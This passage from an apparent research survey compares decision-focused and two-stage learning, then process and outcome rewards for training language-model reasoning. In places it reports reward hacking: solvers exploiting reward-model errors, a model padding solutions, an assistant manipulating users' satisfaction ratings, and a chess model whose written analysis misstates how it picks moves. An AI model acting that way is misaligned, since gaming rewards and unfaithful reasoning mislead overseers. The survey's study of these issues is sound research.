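Even measuring the size of the change is difficult. A common measure, the Wasserstein distance, is roughly how far the values in one dataset would have to move to turn it into the other. Liu argues that such measures don't suit decision problems directly. For example, if both of the investor's costs rise by 10, the data have moved a long way but the best decision stays the same.

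Wen, Fan and Yang (2026), in *3D-Learning*, tested decision-focused training on data that differed from the training data. Their predictor forecasts how much text a language-model service will have to process, and the operator uses the forecast to set computing capacity. Too much capacity wastes some energy, while too little makes the service worse. They trained the predictor on conversation records from Microsoft's Azure service in 2023 and tested it on seven datasets, including conversations from 2024, requests for computer code, and mixtures of the two.

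Their method prepares the predictor for new data. A diffusion model, a kind of network that generates realistic new examples, searches for workloads on which the current predictor would lead to bad decisions. These workloads must stay similar to the real records. The predictor then trains on them, and the search starts again.

This reduced average regret across the seven datasets from 36% with ordinary decision-focused learning to 16%. On the dataset furthest from the training data, regret fell from 68% to 31%. Training took more than twice as long and used 6.8 gigabytes of graphics memory instead of less than 35 megabytes.

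These results also support Liu's point about distance. A mixture of 2023 code requests and 2024 conversations was further from the training data than the 2024 code requests were (0.136 compared with 0.101). Yet ordinary decision-focused learning had a regret of 18% on the mixture and 61% on the 2024 code requests.

Wen and colleagues did not include an ordinary two-stage predictor, so the nearest comparison is a version of their own method that generates difficult workloads but trains on squared prediction error. The decision loss did 6.1% better than squared error on average, but slightly worse on three of the seven datasets, including the one furthest from the training data. In this experiment, preparing for unfamiliar data mattered far more than the choice between the two losses.

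A system can also keep learning as the data change if it receives the true costs after each decision. In *Online Decision-Focused Learning*, decision-focused methods that worked this way chose lower-cost items than a prediction-focused method as the costs changed. This is some evidence for decision-focused learning when data drift, but only where feedback arrives quickly.

*Gen-DFL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deals with data that are very noisy but don't change between training and testing. It replaces the single forecast with a generative model that produces many possible sets of costs, and the optimiser chooses the decision that does best across them. The method can also focus on the worst outcomes, such as the costliest 10%. Its loss adds regret to a measure of how well the generated costs fit the records, so it trains on an intermediate target too.

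| Task (regret, %) | Two-stage | SPO+ | Gen-DFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio, degree 8 | 16.2 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| Knapsack, degree 8 | 21.1 | 22.9 | 19.3 |
| Shortest path, degree 8 | 45.8 | 81.8 | 13.4 |
| Scheduling electricity use | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Hospital beds for COVID-19 | 18.5 | 17.9 | 16.9 |

The differences on the knapsack and hospital-bed tasks are smaller than the variation between runs. The large gap on the shortest-path task is harder to interpret. If road costs add up, predicting their full distribution should give no advantage over a good forecast of their averages. Some of the gap may therefore come from Gen-DFL's more flexible network.

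A fairer test of the decision loss keeps the generative model but trains it only to fit the records. This makes it a two-stage method with a richer intermediate target, a whole distribution. On the portfolio problem, this version had higher regret than the versions that also trained on decisions, at every risk level tested, so the decision loss helped even with the richer target.

### Deliberately altered inputs

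An attacker may be able to change a system's inputs slightly. *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning* (Farhat, 2023) tests such an attack on ten decision-focused methods and one two-stage method. The attack moves every input by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases a chosen loss. That loss was prediction error in one version and regret in the other.

On a knapsack problem based on Irish electricity prices, the methods that initially made the best decisions resisted the first attack but suffered most from the second, while methods that made worse decisions did the opposite. This is partly because Farhat measured robustness by how much the decisions changed, so a method whose decisions were already bad had less room to get worse.

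Two-stage training was among the more robust methods in one version of this problem, but Farhat tested it only against the attack on predictions. Farhat left out the other attack because two-stage training has no decision loss of its own to provide a gradient. A real attacker could use one from another method, so the study doesn't show how two-stage training would compare with the other methods under that attack.

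All the methods held up well on the other two problems, choosing portfolios and finding paths across maps from the video game *Warcraft*. Their predictions on these problems were also close to the true values. Farhat hypothesizes that decisions are more robust when they rest on accurate predictions than on inaccurate ones that happen to work. Three problems are weak evidence, but the later road-grid results show a similar pattern.

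Later work has tried to train models to withstand input errors and attacks. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (Caunhye, Lu and Martin-Barragan, 2026) covers ordinary errors as well as attacks, such as weather data from the wrong location or patients' unreliable reports of whether they take their medicine. Its loss measures regret under the worst input errors within a set limit, and the paper derives a convex surrogate for this loss, similar to the SPO+ surrogate for ordinary regret. In the experiments, the method did better than standard decision-focused training and gave more stable results, but the paper did not focus on comparing it with two-stage training.

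*Decision-Focused Learning in Network Interdiction Games* (2026) trains a traveller's model on examples in which an opponent has already raised some of the costs. As with the generated workloads, protection against the opponent depends on how closely the training examples resemble what happens later.

### Training on both losses

PEAR and Gen-DFL both benefit from combining the two losses, but in a fixed weighted sum one loss can dominate the other. Jeon and colleagues, who had measured how far apart the two gradients can be, proposed combining the gradients' directions instead. Their method scales both gradients to the same length and takes a step in the direction halfway between them. If the gradients point 120° apart, the step is 60° from each, so a small enough step reduces both losses.

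Of the two versions tested, one gives the prediction loss an equal influence throughout, and the other phases it out after about 50 passes through the data. The table gives regret as a fraction of the worst possible, averaged over ten runs. In the harder form of budget allocation, the model also had to predict 500 irrelevant quantities.

| Training loss | Knapsack | Budget allocation | Harder budget allocation | Portfolio |
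|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.360 | 0.425 | 0.577 | 0.515 |
| Decision only | 0.330 | 0.163 | 0.387 | 0.517 |
| Sum with equal weights | 0.219 | 0.380 | 0.533 | 0.512 |
| Halfway step throughout | 0.201 | 0.102 | 0.278 | 0.504 |
| Halfway step, then decision only | 0.204 | 0.100 | 0.288 | 0.504 |

On budget allocation, the equally weighted sum was close to training on predictions alone. The halfway step had lower regret than either loss alone on every task, although the runs varied a lot and the differences on the portfolio task were tiny. Surprisingly, it made almost no difference whether the prediction loss stayed until the end. Keeping it does not appear to worsen decisions, but Jeon and colleagues did not report how accurate the resulting predictions were.

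Decision-focused fine-tuning (*DFF*; Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) puts a firm limit on the loss of accuracy. It adds a small correction network to a finished two-stage model. This network trains on the decision loss, but it can only multiply each prediction by a factor between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With ε at 0.1, it could lower the traveller's forecast of 1.05 to 0.945, which is enough to change the route. With ε at 0.02, it could lower the forecast only to 1.029, and the traveller would still take the wrong route.

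The limit gives a guarantee. For $d$ predictions $\hat c$ and their corrected values $\tilde c$,

$$\text{RMSE}(\tilde c, c) \;\le\; \text{RMSE}(\hat c, c) + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt d}\,\lVert \hat c\rVert_2$$

where RMSE is the square root of the mean squared error. If every prediction is about 10 and ε is 0.2, the correction can add at most 2 to this error. The bound holds for any input, including unfamiliar ones, because the limit is built into the network. It doesn't stop the original model from becoming less accurate on new data.

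Yang and colleagues tried DFF on data from DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company that divides a subsidy budget among 105 cities. The company's two-stage model predicts how effective the subsidies will be.

| Model | Regret | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 2.54% | 0.45 |
| Neural network trained with SPO+ | 2.40% | 2.04 |
| Two-stage model with DFF | 2.39% | 0.49 |

DFF matched the decisions of SPO+ while increasing the prediction error by 9%, whereas the network trained with SPO+ had more than four times the two-stage model's error. DiDi also predicts the same quantity with a simulator, which gradient-based training can't adjust directly. Correcting the simulator's output reduced regret from 2.79% to 2.11% and raised the error by less than 1%. Once ε passed about 0.2, regret stopped falling but the error kept growing.

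The gains were much smaller on synthetic problems. On one network-flow dataset, regret fell only from 4.88% to 4.81%. On one portfolio dataset, DFF reduced it from 16.08% to 15.97%, but an ordinary two-stage neural network had a regret of 14.46%. Yang and colleagues explain that DFF started from a weaker model and that the limit kept it from moving far enough from that model.

The DFF experiments did not include new constraints. But DFF leaves the original model unchanged, so a company whose task changes can switch off the correction and go back to the two-stage predictions without retraining.

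## Does rewarding each step or only the answer train better reasoning?

Before researchers can train a language model on its reasoning steps, a person or a program has to judge whether each step is right, whereas the cost of a road is already on record.

### Where step labels come from

The most direct way to label steps is to ask people. Uesato and colleagues had annotators mark the first major mistake in each solution, then discarded about a fifth of the data because some annotators often disagreed with the others and some problems were ambiguous. That left 1,560 solutions with 9,856 labelled steps. Labelling by hand is slow, and harder mathematics requires annotators with expert knowledge.

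A cheaper method, which *MM-PRM* (2025) calls Monte Carlo estimation, has a model try to finish the solution several times from each step, and scores the step by how often those attempts reach the right answer. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed after step 3 but only 2 of 16 after step 4, step 4 is probably a mistake. Nobody has to read the steps, but the scores can mislead. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* that a model can sometimes reach the right answer from a wrong step, which then gets a good score.

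Programs can check some steps exactly, such as whether 3 × 2 = 6 or whether a chess move captures a pawn. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts these checks with process reward models, which only predict whether a step is right. A model rewarded according to those predictions can learn to exploit their errors, as *VeriGate* (2026) warns. Exact checks are harder to exploit, but they work only if a program can find the claim in the text and compute the correct value.

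### Selecting answers and training models

Developers can use a score to choose among finished solutions or to train the model that writes them, but results for one use may not hold for the other.

To select an answer, the system has the model write many solutions to the same problem, scores them with a reward model, and returns the highest-scoring one. This doesn't change the model that wrote them. A process reward model scores each step, so the step scores have to be combined into one score per solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) multiply the estimated probabilities that each step is correct. Ten steps at 0.95 give a total of 0.60, while nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.3 give 0.27, so a single doubtful step can give a solution a low score. A simpler method, majority voting, picks the most common final answer and needs no reward model.

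Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, by making solutions that earned a high reward more likely in future. Many recent experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of solutions to one question, and solution $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets an *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose 4 of 16 solutions to a question reach the right answer, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each right solution then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes every word of the right solutions more likely, including any bad steps, and every word of the wrong ones less likely, including any good steps. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. Step scores could still distinguish a solution that failed on its last line from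 one that failed on its first.

### Similar answers, different reasoning

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison of the two methods on a language task. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of primary-school math word problems.

The study's most process-based method trained the model to imitate the full human-written solutions in the dataset. Its most outcome-based method started from a prompt with five worked examples. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, software kept those with the right answer, and the model trained on them before writing a new batch. This cycle is a simple form of reinforcement learning. The study also tested adding reward models, either only to select answers or for training as well.

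The table gives the share of problems with a wrong final answer and, among solutions with the right answer, the share in which human raters found at least one wrong step.

| Training | Selection | Wrong answer | Flawed reasoning behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answer check only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
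| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Outcome reward model, no imitation | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

In the first two rows, the answers are about equally good, but flawed reasoning is much more common after training on answers alone. Checking answers also took far less work, because it needed only a number for each problem, not a written solution. The figures for reasoning are imprecise. Raters checked 200 solutions for each model, and the 19.8% falls to 7.9% if an error counts only when both raters saw it, or rises to 31.7% if it counts when either did. For the 11.4%, the range is 4.8% to 18.0%.

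The outcome reward model unexpectedly learned to judge steps. Although it was trained only on whether final answers were right, its scores agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with final-answer labels 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model found it easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer. Training the solver on this model's scores instead of on a check of the final answer reduced the rate of flawed reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%, without any human labels for steps.

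In the last two rows, the two reward models performed almost equally when each was used for both training and selection. This is a weak test, because the process reward model started as a copy of the outcome reward model and was then trained on only the 1,560 annotated solutions. Uesato and colleagues also expect the two kinds of feedback to agree more in mathematics than elsewhere, since a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other tasks, bad behaviour can improve the measured result, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

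### Step scores on competition mathematics

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected far more step feedback on harder problems. They gathered about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to competition questions from the MATH dataset. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. The labellers mostly saw solutions that the current process reward model had scored highly despite a wrong answer, so the model must have missed a mistake.

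A version of GPT-4 then wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The process reward model selected a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for majority voting. Its lead over the outcome reward model widened as the number of solutions grew. On 234 questions from newer science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

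The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. They used the large process reward model in place of human labellers and trained three small reward models on the same solutions. One was trained with labels for each step, one with the large model's label for the whole solution, and one with labels based on whether the final answer was correct.

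Step labels were best at every amount of data, and whole-solution verdicts were better than answer checks. The verdicts helped because they could reject a right answer reached by wrong reasoning. Step labels presumably helped more because they also showed where the first mistake was. Lightman and colleagues also found that a small amount of step feedback did about as well as a large amount of answer feedback, which may explain why Uesato and colleagues had found similar answer accuracy with both.

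Lightman and colleagues used step scores only to select solutions. They didn't reward the model that wrote the solutions for correct steps, although OpenAI announced the work as training a model "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning". OpenAI also reported a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method improved performance instead of reducing it, at least in mathematics. The researchers judged solutions only by their final answers, so they didn't measure whether the selected reasoning was sound. They also didn't test whether training a solver on step scores would improve its reasoning.

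### Why DeepSeek rewarded only answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes large-scale reinforcement learning with hardly any feedback on reasoning. Its first model, R1-Zero, received one rule-based reward for a correct answer and another for placing its reasoning between the required markers. To check correctness, a program compared final math answers with known ones and ran code on test cases.

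R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and reached 86.7% with majority voting. Its solutions grew longer, and it increasingly went back to check earlier steps, although nobody had rewarded either change. Accuracy here counts only correct final answers, so it doesn't show whether the reasoning was sound.

DeepSeek's researchers gave several reasons for not using reward models, of either kind, to train reasoning:

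- In large-scale reinforcement learning, the solver can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes.
- Retraining the reward model to keep up takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process.
- For process reward models in particular, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and hard to tell whether it is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling is difficult to scale up.

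They also suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They still found process reward models good at ranking finished solutions, the use Lightman and colleagues had tested, but thought the benefit in training was too small to justify the extra computation. They didn't give figures for this comparison.

Rewarding only the answer works only if the model already gets some answers right. R1-Zero wrote 16 solutions to each training question. If a model solves a question 15.6% of the time, at least one solution in 16 will be right about 93% of the time. If it solves the question once in a thousand attempts, that chance is under 2%, and training will rarely have a right answer to reward. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati gives a similar explanation of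 the results, saying that if the right answer is already among the base model's 15 or so most probable guesses, training can make it the most probable one.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, mainly English and Chinese. To correct this, DeepSeek first trained the final model, R1, on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. It then added a small reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered R1's performance but made its reasoning easier to follow. For general requests, DeepSeek did use reward models. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, while the safety model scored the reasoning too. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because using them for longer risked reward hacking. R1 therefore had more process supervision than its reputation suggests, but none of it rewarded correct mathematical steps.

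Other researchers have had more success with learned step scores. For *Stop Summation* (2025), Cheng, Li and colleagues trained a process reward model on Lightman and colleagues' labels and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter solver. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the solver answered 49.3% of questions correctly with step scores alone, 48.3% with answer checks alone and 53.3% with both. Adding answer checks for a tenth of the training also reduced reward hacking. The comparison measured only the accuracy of answers, but it showed that a process reward model was usable in training at this scale.

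In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that developers often train reasoning models only on whether the final answer is correct. They cite DeepSeek-R1 and Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Both developers describe their training in detail, so these examples are weak evidence about companies that disclose less. Kim and colleagues also cite a later DeepSeek paper, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), on how rewarding only the answer can give full credit to flawed reasoning.

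### Checking each claim exactly

Kim and colleagues tested whether exact checks could improve reasoning without making answers worse. They mainly used chess puzzles, in which a model estimates its chance of winning after each of several candidate moves, then picks one. Stockfish, a strong chess program, supplied the correct values.

The models first imitated 10,000 analyses written in a fixed format so that software could find every claim. One version was then rewarded only for the quality of its chosen move. The other was also rewarded for correct claims about captures, checks, win rates and likely continuations, with more weight on the kinds of claim it was still getting wrong. Both versions had their rewards added into one number for the whole solution, so even the second version's training did not directly link rewards to individual sentences.

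| Model and training | Best move found | Average error in win rate (percentage points) | Chose the move it had rated highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, imitation only | 21.2% | 31.0 | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, then move reward only | 53.4% | 45.2 | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, then both rewards | 53.6% | 21.8 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, imitation only | 21.5% | 34.6 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, then move reward only | 54.1% | 73.2 | 31.2% |
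| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, then both rewards | 54.5% | 28.6 | 98.5% |

Rewarding only the move greatly improved play but made the written analysis worse. The Llama model's estimates were off by 73 percentage points on average, whereas always answering 50% would be off by at most 50. Qwen3-8B began to analyse the same move repeatedly, and the number of different candidate moves it considered per position fell from 2.20 to 1.65. Adding rewards for the claims in the analysis fixed these problems without weakening play.

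This resembles Wilder and colleagues' advertising network, which chose good channels even though its predictions were far too high. But that network's choices followed from its predictions, whereas the Llama model picked a move other than its highest-rated one in 69% of positions. The model was evidently choosing moves in some way that its written analysis didn't show.

The training rewards and the reasoning tests checked many of the same claims, so better scores on those tests are partly to be expected. As a separate check, Kim and colleagues had three other language models rate the analyses from 1 to 5. At equal accuracy, the versions trained on both rewards averaged 3.4 and 3.3, while versions trained only on moves averaged 2.6 and 2.3. However, the move-only versions in this comparison had skipped the imitation stage, which may account for some of the difference.

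Kim and colleagues then repeated the experiment on GSM8K with a model of 0.6 billion parameters. Under either reward scheme, the model answered about 76% of problems correctly, up from 45% after imitation. With answer rewards alone, 66% of the arithmetic in the solutions was correct, and the final answer matched the conclusion of the reasoning in 62% of cases. With both rewards, these figures were 90% and 89%.

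The study measured both answers and reasoning, but correct arithmetic is only part of sound reasoning. The face-mask solution, for instance, would pass the arithmetic check.

### Mixing step and answer rewards in a small model

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) varied the balance between step and answer rewards while training a model with only half a billion parameters on GSM8K. The step reward was the share of the model's calculations that matched those in a reference solution, with a penalty if the model wrote more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference. The answer reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

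They scored answers to all 1,319 test questions. For some versions, they also checked the responses to 45 questions for *valid reasoning*, meaning no contradictions, faulty transformations or unsupported jumps.

| Reward | Right answers | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.4% | not reported |
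| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% | not reported |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% |

Palandye and colleagues found that training on step rewards alone gave the most right answers but the least valid reasoning. The finding about reasoning contradicts their summary, in which they conclude that step rewards improved both accuracy and reasoning. The model also padded its solutions, which differed from the reference length by an average of 6.5 steps, compared with 3.6 after training on answers alone. Repeating a correct calculation did not lower the step reward until the length penalty applied.

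A small answer reward seems to have removed most of the padding and lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points. But Palandye and colleagues trained each version only once, and the difference between 22% and 60% is 17 questions out of 45. The ten-point accuracy gap between rewarding steps alone and rewarding answers alone is too large to come from the choice of test questions, though another training run might change it.

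The step reward also used more information than the answer reward, because it drew on complete reference solutions. The last calculation in a solution usually gives the answer, so a model trained on steps alone was still learning from answers. Partial credit may be especially useful for a small model that often fails. But the step reward would penalise a valid method that differed from the reference, which matters more for harder problems that can be solved in many ways.

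### Learning to check steps from answers alone

Fan and colleagues trained models to judge solutions instead of writing them. In their method, TIPS, a model reads a solution, writes out its thoughts, labels each step right or wrong, and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. The reward depends only on whether that verdict is correct. The step labels receive no direct feedback, but checking the steps carefully should lead to better verdicts, and training then makes careful checking more likely.

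For example, one solution gave 0 raised to a huge power as 1, based on the rule that any positive number raised to the power 0 is 1. The second step swaps the base and the exponent, and a model that detects this has a good reason to reject the answer.

A model with 4 billion parameters improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench after training on just 3,200 solutions labelled right or wrong. The test requires a model to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none, and the score combines success at both. A 7-billion-parameter process reward model trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels scored 56.5, and one with 72 billion parameters, trained on automatic labels, scored 78.3. These results show that a good step-checker can be trained without step labels, which extends what Uesato and colleagues noticed in their outcome reward model. They don't show that answer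 labels are better than step labels, because the models differed in much more than their labels.

The improvement depended on the model writing out its thoughts. When Fan and colleagues had a similar model output its labels directly, training raised its score by 0.7 points instead of 13.9. The improvement also depended on the starting model. A weaker one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, quickly got better at judging whole solutions, but its accuracy at checking steps peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues think it found a shortcut for guessing whether a solution was wrong without locating the mistake.

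Gains were smaller when the models judged agents, which use software tools for tasks such as searching for information. The 4-billion-parameter model's success at finding an agent's first error rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%. An agent can fail because it never took a necessary action, and then there may be no clearly wrong step to find.

Fan and colleagues measured how well models judge reasoning and tested whether this helps select answers. Choosing among eight solutions, the trained checker picked a right answer 73.3% of the time across five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 67.8% for majority voting. But the same model had already reached 72.8% before training. Training improved its ability to find mistakes by 25 points but raised the accuracy of the selected answers by only half a point. The researchers did not use the checker to train a solver.

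### Reasoning without words

All the models so far reasoned in words, so even answer-based training had some readable steps to work on. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Leong and colleagues, 2026) studied models that reason in hidden vectors, which are long lists of numbers that the network passes to itself. These vectors can hold more information than words, but people can't read them directly.

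Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on an enlarged version of GSM8K. In the step-supervised versions, the model replaced the written steps with hidden vectors one at a time, learning at each stage to predict the remaining steps in words. In the most successful version, the vectors also had to hold enough information for a second network to reconstruct each step in words.

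| Form of reasoning | Training | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Answer only | 18.7% |
| Hidden vectors | Answer only | 18.3% at best |
| Hidden vectors | Gradual replacement of written steps | 31.2% |
| Hidden vectors | Gradual replacement and reconstruction | 39.1% |
| Words | Imitating written steps | 43.1% |

With feedback only on the answer, models did no better with hidden reasoning than without it. Chen and colleagues traced this partly to the gradient, which was concentrated on the first hidden step and much weaker on the later ones, so the models learned little at those later steps.

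Accuracy also depended on how the researchers supervised the vectors. When they trained each vector to match a fixed numerical summary of the written step, accuracy reached only 23.2%. The reconstruction method let the network store the information in any form from which the second network could recover the words. This method reached 34.9% with one vector per step and did better with two.

Chen and colleagues measured how often the models answered correctly and how much of the written reasoning they could recover from the vectors. Models with more recoverable steps generally gave more right answers. But recoverable reasoning can still be unsound, and they did not grade the steps for logical errors.

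Their experiment also doesn't show how much of the failure came from the lack of words. The model that reasoned in words was trained to imitate written steps, and no version wrote out its reasoning while training only on answers. GPT-2 may have been too weak to learn from answers alone, with or without words. Fan and colleagues' experiment with direct labels is better evidence that words matter, because it used one model and the same answer labels with and without written thoughts. Words probably help because a model trained on large amounts of text can already write plausible steps, whereas it has not learned to use hidden vectors in the same way. Answer rewards then only have to make the better written steps more common.

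## Do the results from optimisation carry over to language models?

The theorems about optimisation assume conditions that written reasoning often doesn't meet. Similar results in the two fields, such as those from the advertising network and the chess model, therefore don't show that the theorems apply to language models.

### Where the correspondence breaks down

Random noise in recorded road costs averages out as more records accumulate, but errors in step labels may not, because the labels are judgements. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the example of a compliance assistant that reasons through 12 legal steps, each of which a human expert or a process reward model would have to mark right or wrong. If those judges tend to accept arguments that sound right but aren't, collecting more labels doesn't remove the bias. The proofs that two-stage training can need less data assume records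 without this kind of bias.

A language model can also write correct steps and still give a wrong answer, because no fixed solver computes the answer from those steps. Theorems guaranteeing that a small prediction error leads to a small regret therefore have no direct counterpart for language models. Reppert and colleagues' second model call partly restores the link between the steps and the answer, but it can also make mistakes.

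Finally, regret measures how far a decision falls short of the best one on the true objective. In mathematics, checking the final answer comes close to measuring the true objective. For advice or open-ended research, developers often have to train on somebody's approval, which may differ from what the developers want. The comparison with optimisation is therefore closest in mathematics, where most of the experiments on step and answer rewards took place.

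### How much data do worked solutions save?

A developer can show a model complete worked solutions or grade the steps in the model's own attempts. *CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) studied worked solutions by comparing a learner that sees questions, steps and answers with one that sees only questions and answers. Both learners are scored only on their answers to new questions.

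Suppose a wrong rule gives a different answer from the true rule on 1% of questions, but a different step or answer on half of them. Each worked solution then has a 50% chance of showing that the rule is wrong, so a learner needs only five to rule it out with 95% confidence, compared with 299 examples that give only the answer.

Altabaa and colleagues turn this into a general measure. For a wrong rule $h$, they take

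$$\mathcal I(h) = -\ln P(h \text{ gives the same steps and answer as the true rule})$$

which is 0.69 in the example. The *chain-of-thought information* $\mathcal I(\varepsilon)$ is the lowest such value among all the rules in the family that get more than a share ε of answers wrong. If the family $\mathcal H$ has a finite number of rules and includes the true one, the number of worked solutions needed is at most

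$$\frac{\ln|\mathcal H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\mathcal I(\varepsilon)}$$

where δ is the accepted chance of failure. For answers alone, the denominator is ε. Since $\mathcal I(\varepsilon)$ is never smaller than ε, seeing the steps can't make learning harder under these conditions. It doesn't help either if the steps are unrelated to the answer.

In simulations, worked solutions cut the data needed by a factor of about 5 for learning a rule that generated 16 symbols, each from a weighted sum of the previous eight. They cut it by a factor of between 100 and 1,000 for learning simple machines that change state as they read a string of ten symbols, where the worked solution was the sequence of states. A single sequence reveals many of a machine's transitions, and most of the information came from the early part of the sequence.

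Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) proved in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* that with worked solutions, the amount of data needed stays below a limit that doesn't depend on the solution's length. With answers alone, it can stay constant, grow in proportion to the length, or grow at almost any rate in between. A model that writes one symbol at a time applies the same rule at every position, so a solution of 1,000 symbols contains 1,000 examples of that rule, while the final symbol shows only the combined effect of all 1,000 applications.

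These theorems assume that every question has one correct output, which suits yes-or-no questions better than mathematical proofs. Hanneke and colleagues leave open what happens when many different proofs are valid. Reproducing a particular chain of thought is also a stricter test than answering correctly. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) studies this test, in which one wrong token anywhere counts as failure, and notes that guarantees for the chain can differ from guarantees for the answer.

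### What is a correct model family for reasoning?

For worked solutions, a correct model family must contain a rule that produces both the right answers and the steps in the data. Altabaa and colleagues give a counterexample in which one rule in the family answers every question correctly, but no rule ever reproduces the recorded steps. All the rules then tie on the number of mistakes in their solutions, so a learner that picks the rule with the fewest may choose one that gets most answers wrong. A learner that ignores the steps avoids this problem.

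The example is extreme because any difference in the steps counts as complete failure. Training that gives credit for each correct token would probably do less harm. But the problem is similar to fitting straight lines to steep cost curves, where training for accuracy that the model couldn't achieve made the decisions worse.

Reasoning adds another problem, because there may be several good ways to reach an answer. Suppose a model has to add the numbers from 1 to 100, and the labelled solutions add one number at a time. If the model gets each of the 99 additions right 99.9% of the time, it gets the whole sum right about 91% of the time. It could instead pair the numbers and multiply 50 by 101. If this takes three steps and the model gets each right 99% of the time, it gets the sum right about 97% of the time. Rewarding only the steps in the labelled solutions would push the model towards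 the less reliable method.

A person who judged each step on its merits would accept both methods, so the important question is whether the labels allow a good route. Matching a reference solution, as Palandye and colleagues did, allows the fewest routes. Human judges accept any route they can follow. Exact checks of individual claims, as in the chess experiment, leave the choice of route largely open.

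Step supervision should therefore help, or at least do little harm, when the labels accept a route that the model can carry out about as well as any other. It should reduce accuracy when the model could use a better route that the labels reject.

Using a more capable model may also have the opposite effect to the one found in the optimisation studies. In those studies, intermediate targets reduced performance less when the network was more flexible, because it could fit the true costs more closely. A more capable language model can also reproduce the labelled steps more accurately, but it may be able to use more methods that people can't follow or haven't thought of. Restricting it to human methods could then reduce its performance more.

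No experiment seems to have tested this prediction directly. DeepSeek's researchers suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit their model, but gave no figures. The experiments on primary-school word problems provide little evidence either way, because the usual solutions to such problems are already good routes to the answer. The closest evidence comes from the models that reasoned in hidden vectors, which did much better when they learned how to store each step than when every vector had to match a fixed summary. The form of an intermediate target can therefore matter a lot, although even training on fixed summaries worked better than training on answers alone.

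A direct test would need problems that can be solved by a method known to suit the network better than the labelled one. Researchers could then train the same network with labels that accept only the worse method, with labels that accept both, and with answers alone.

### Can feedback on the result be enough?

The theory of worked solutions compares learners that see the steps with learners that don't. In reinforcement learning, the learner can usually see all the steps of an attempt, and the question is whether it also needs a score for each one. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that one score for the whole attempt can be nearly as good as a score for each step.

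Their learner has a fixed set of $n$ past attempts, each with $H$ steps. Every step earns a reward, but the learner sees only the total for each attempt. It fits a model of the step rewards so that their sums match the recorded totals, uses it to fill in the missing rewards, and can then run any method designed for step feedback. This is much like working out the travel time of each road from the total times of past trips.

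Let $J(\pi)$ be the average total reward from acting according to a policy π, and let $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ be the estimate from the filled-in rewards. If the true reward model is one of the $|\mathcal R|$ candidates, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant factor,

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\ln(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

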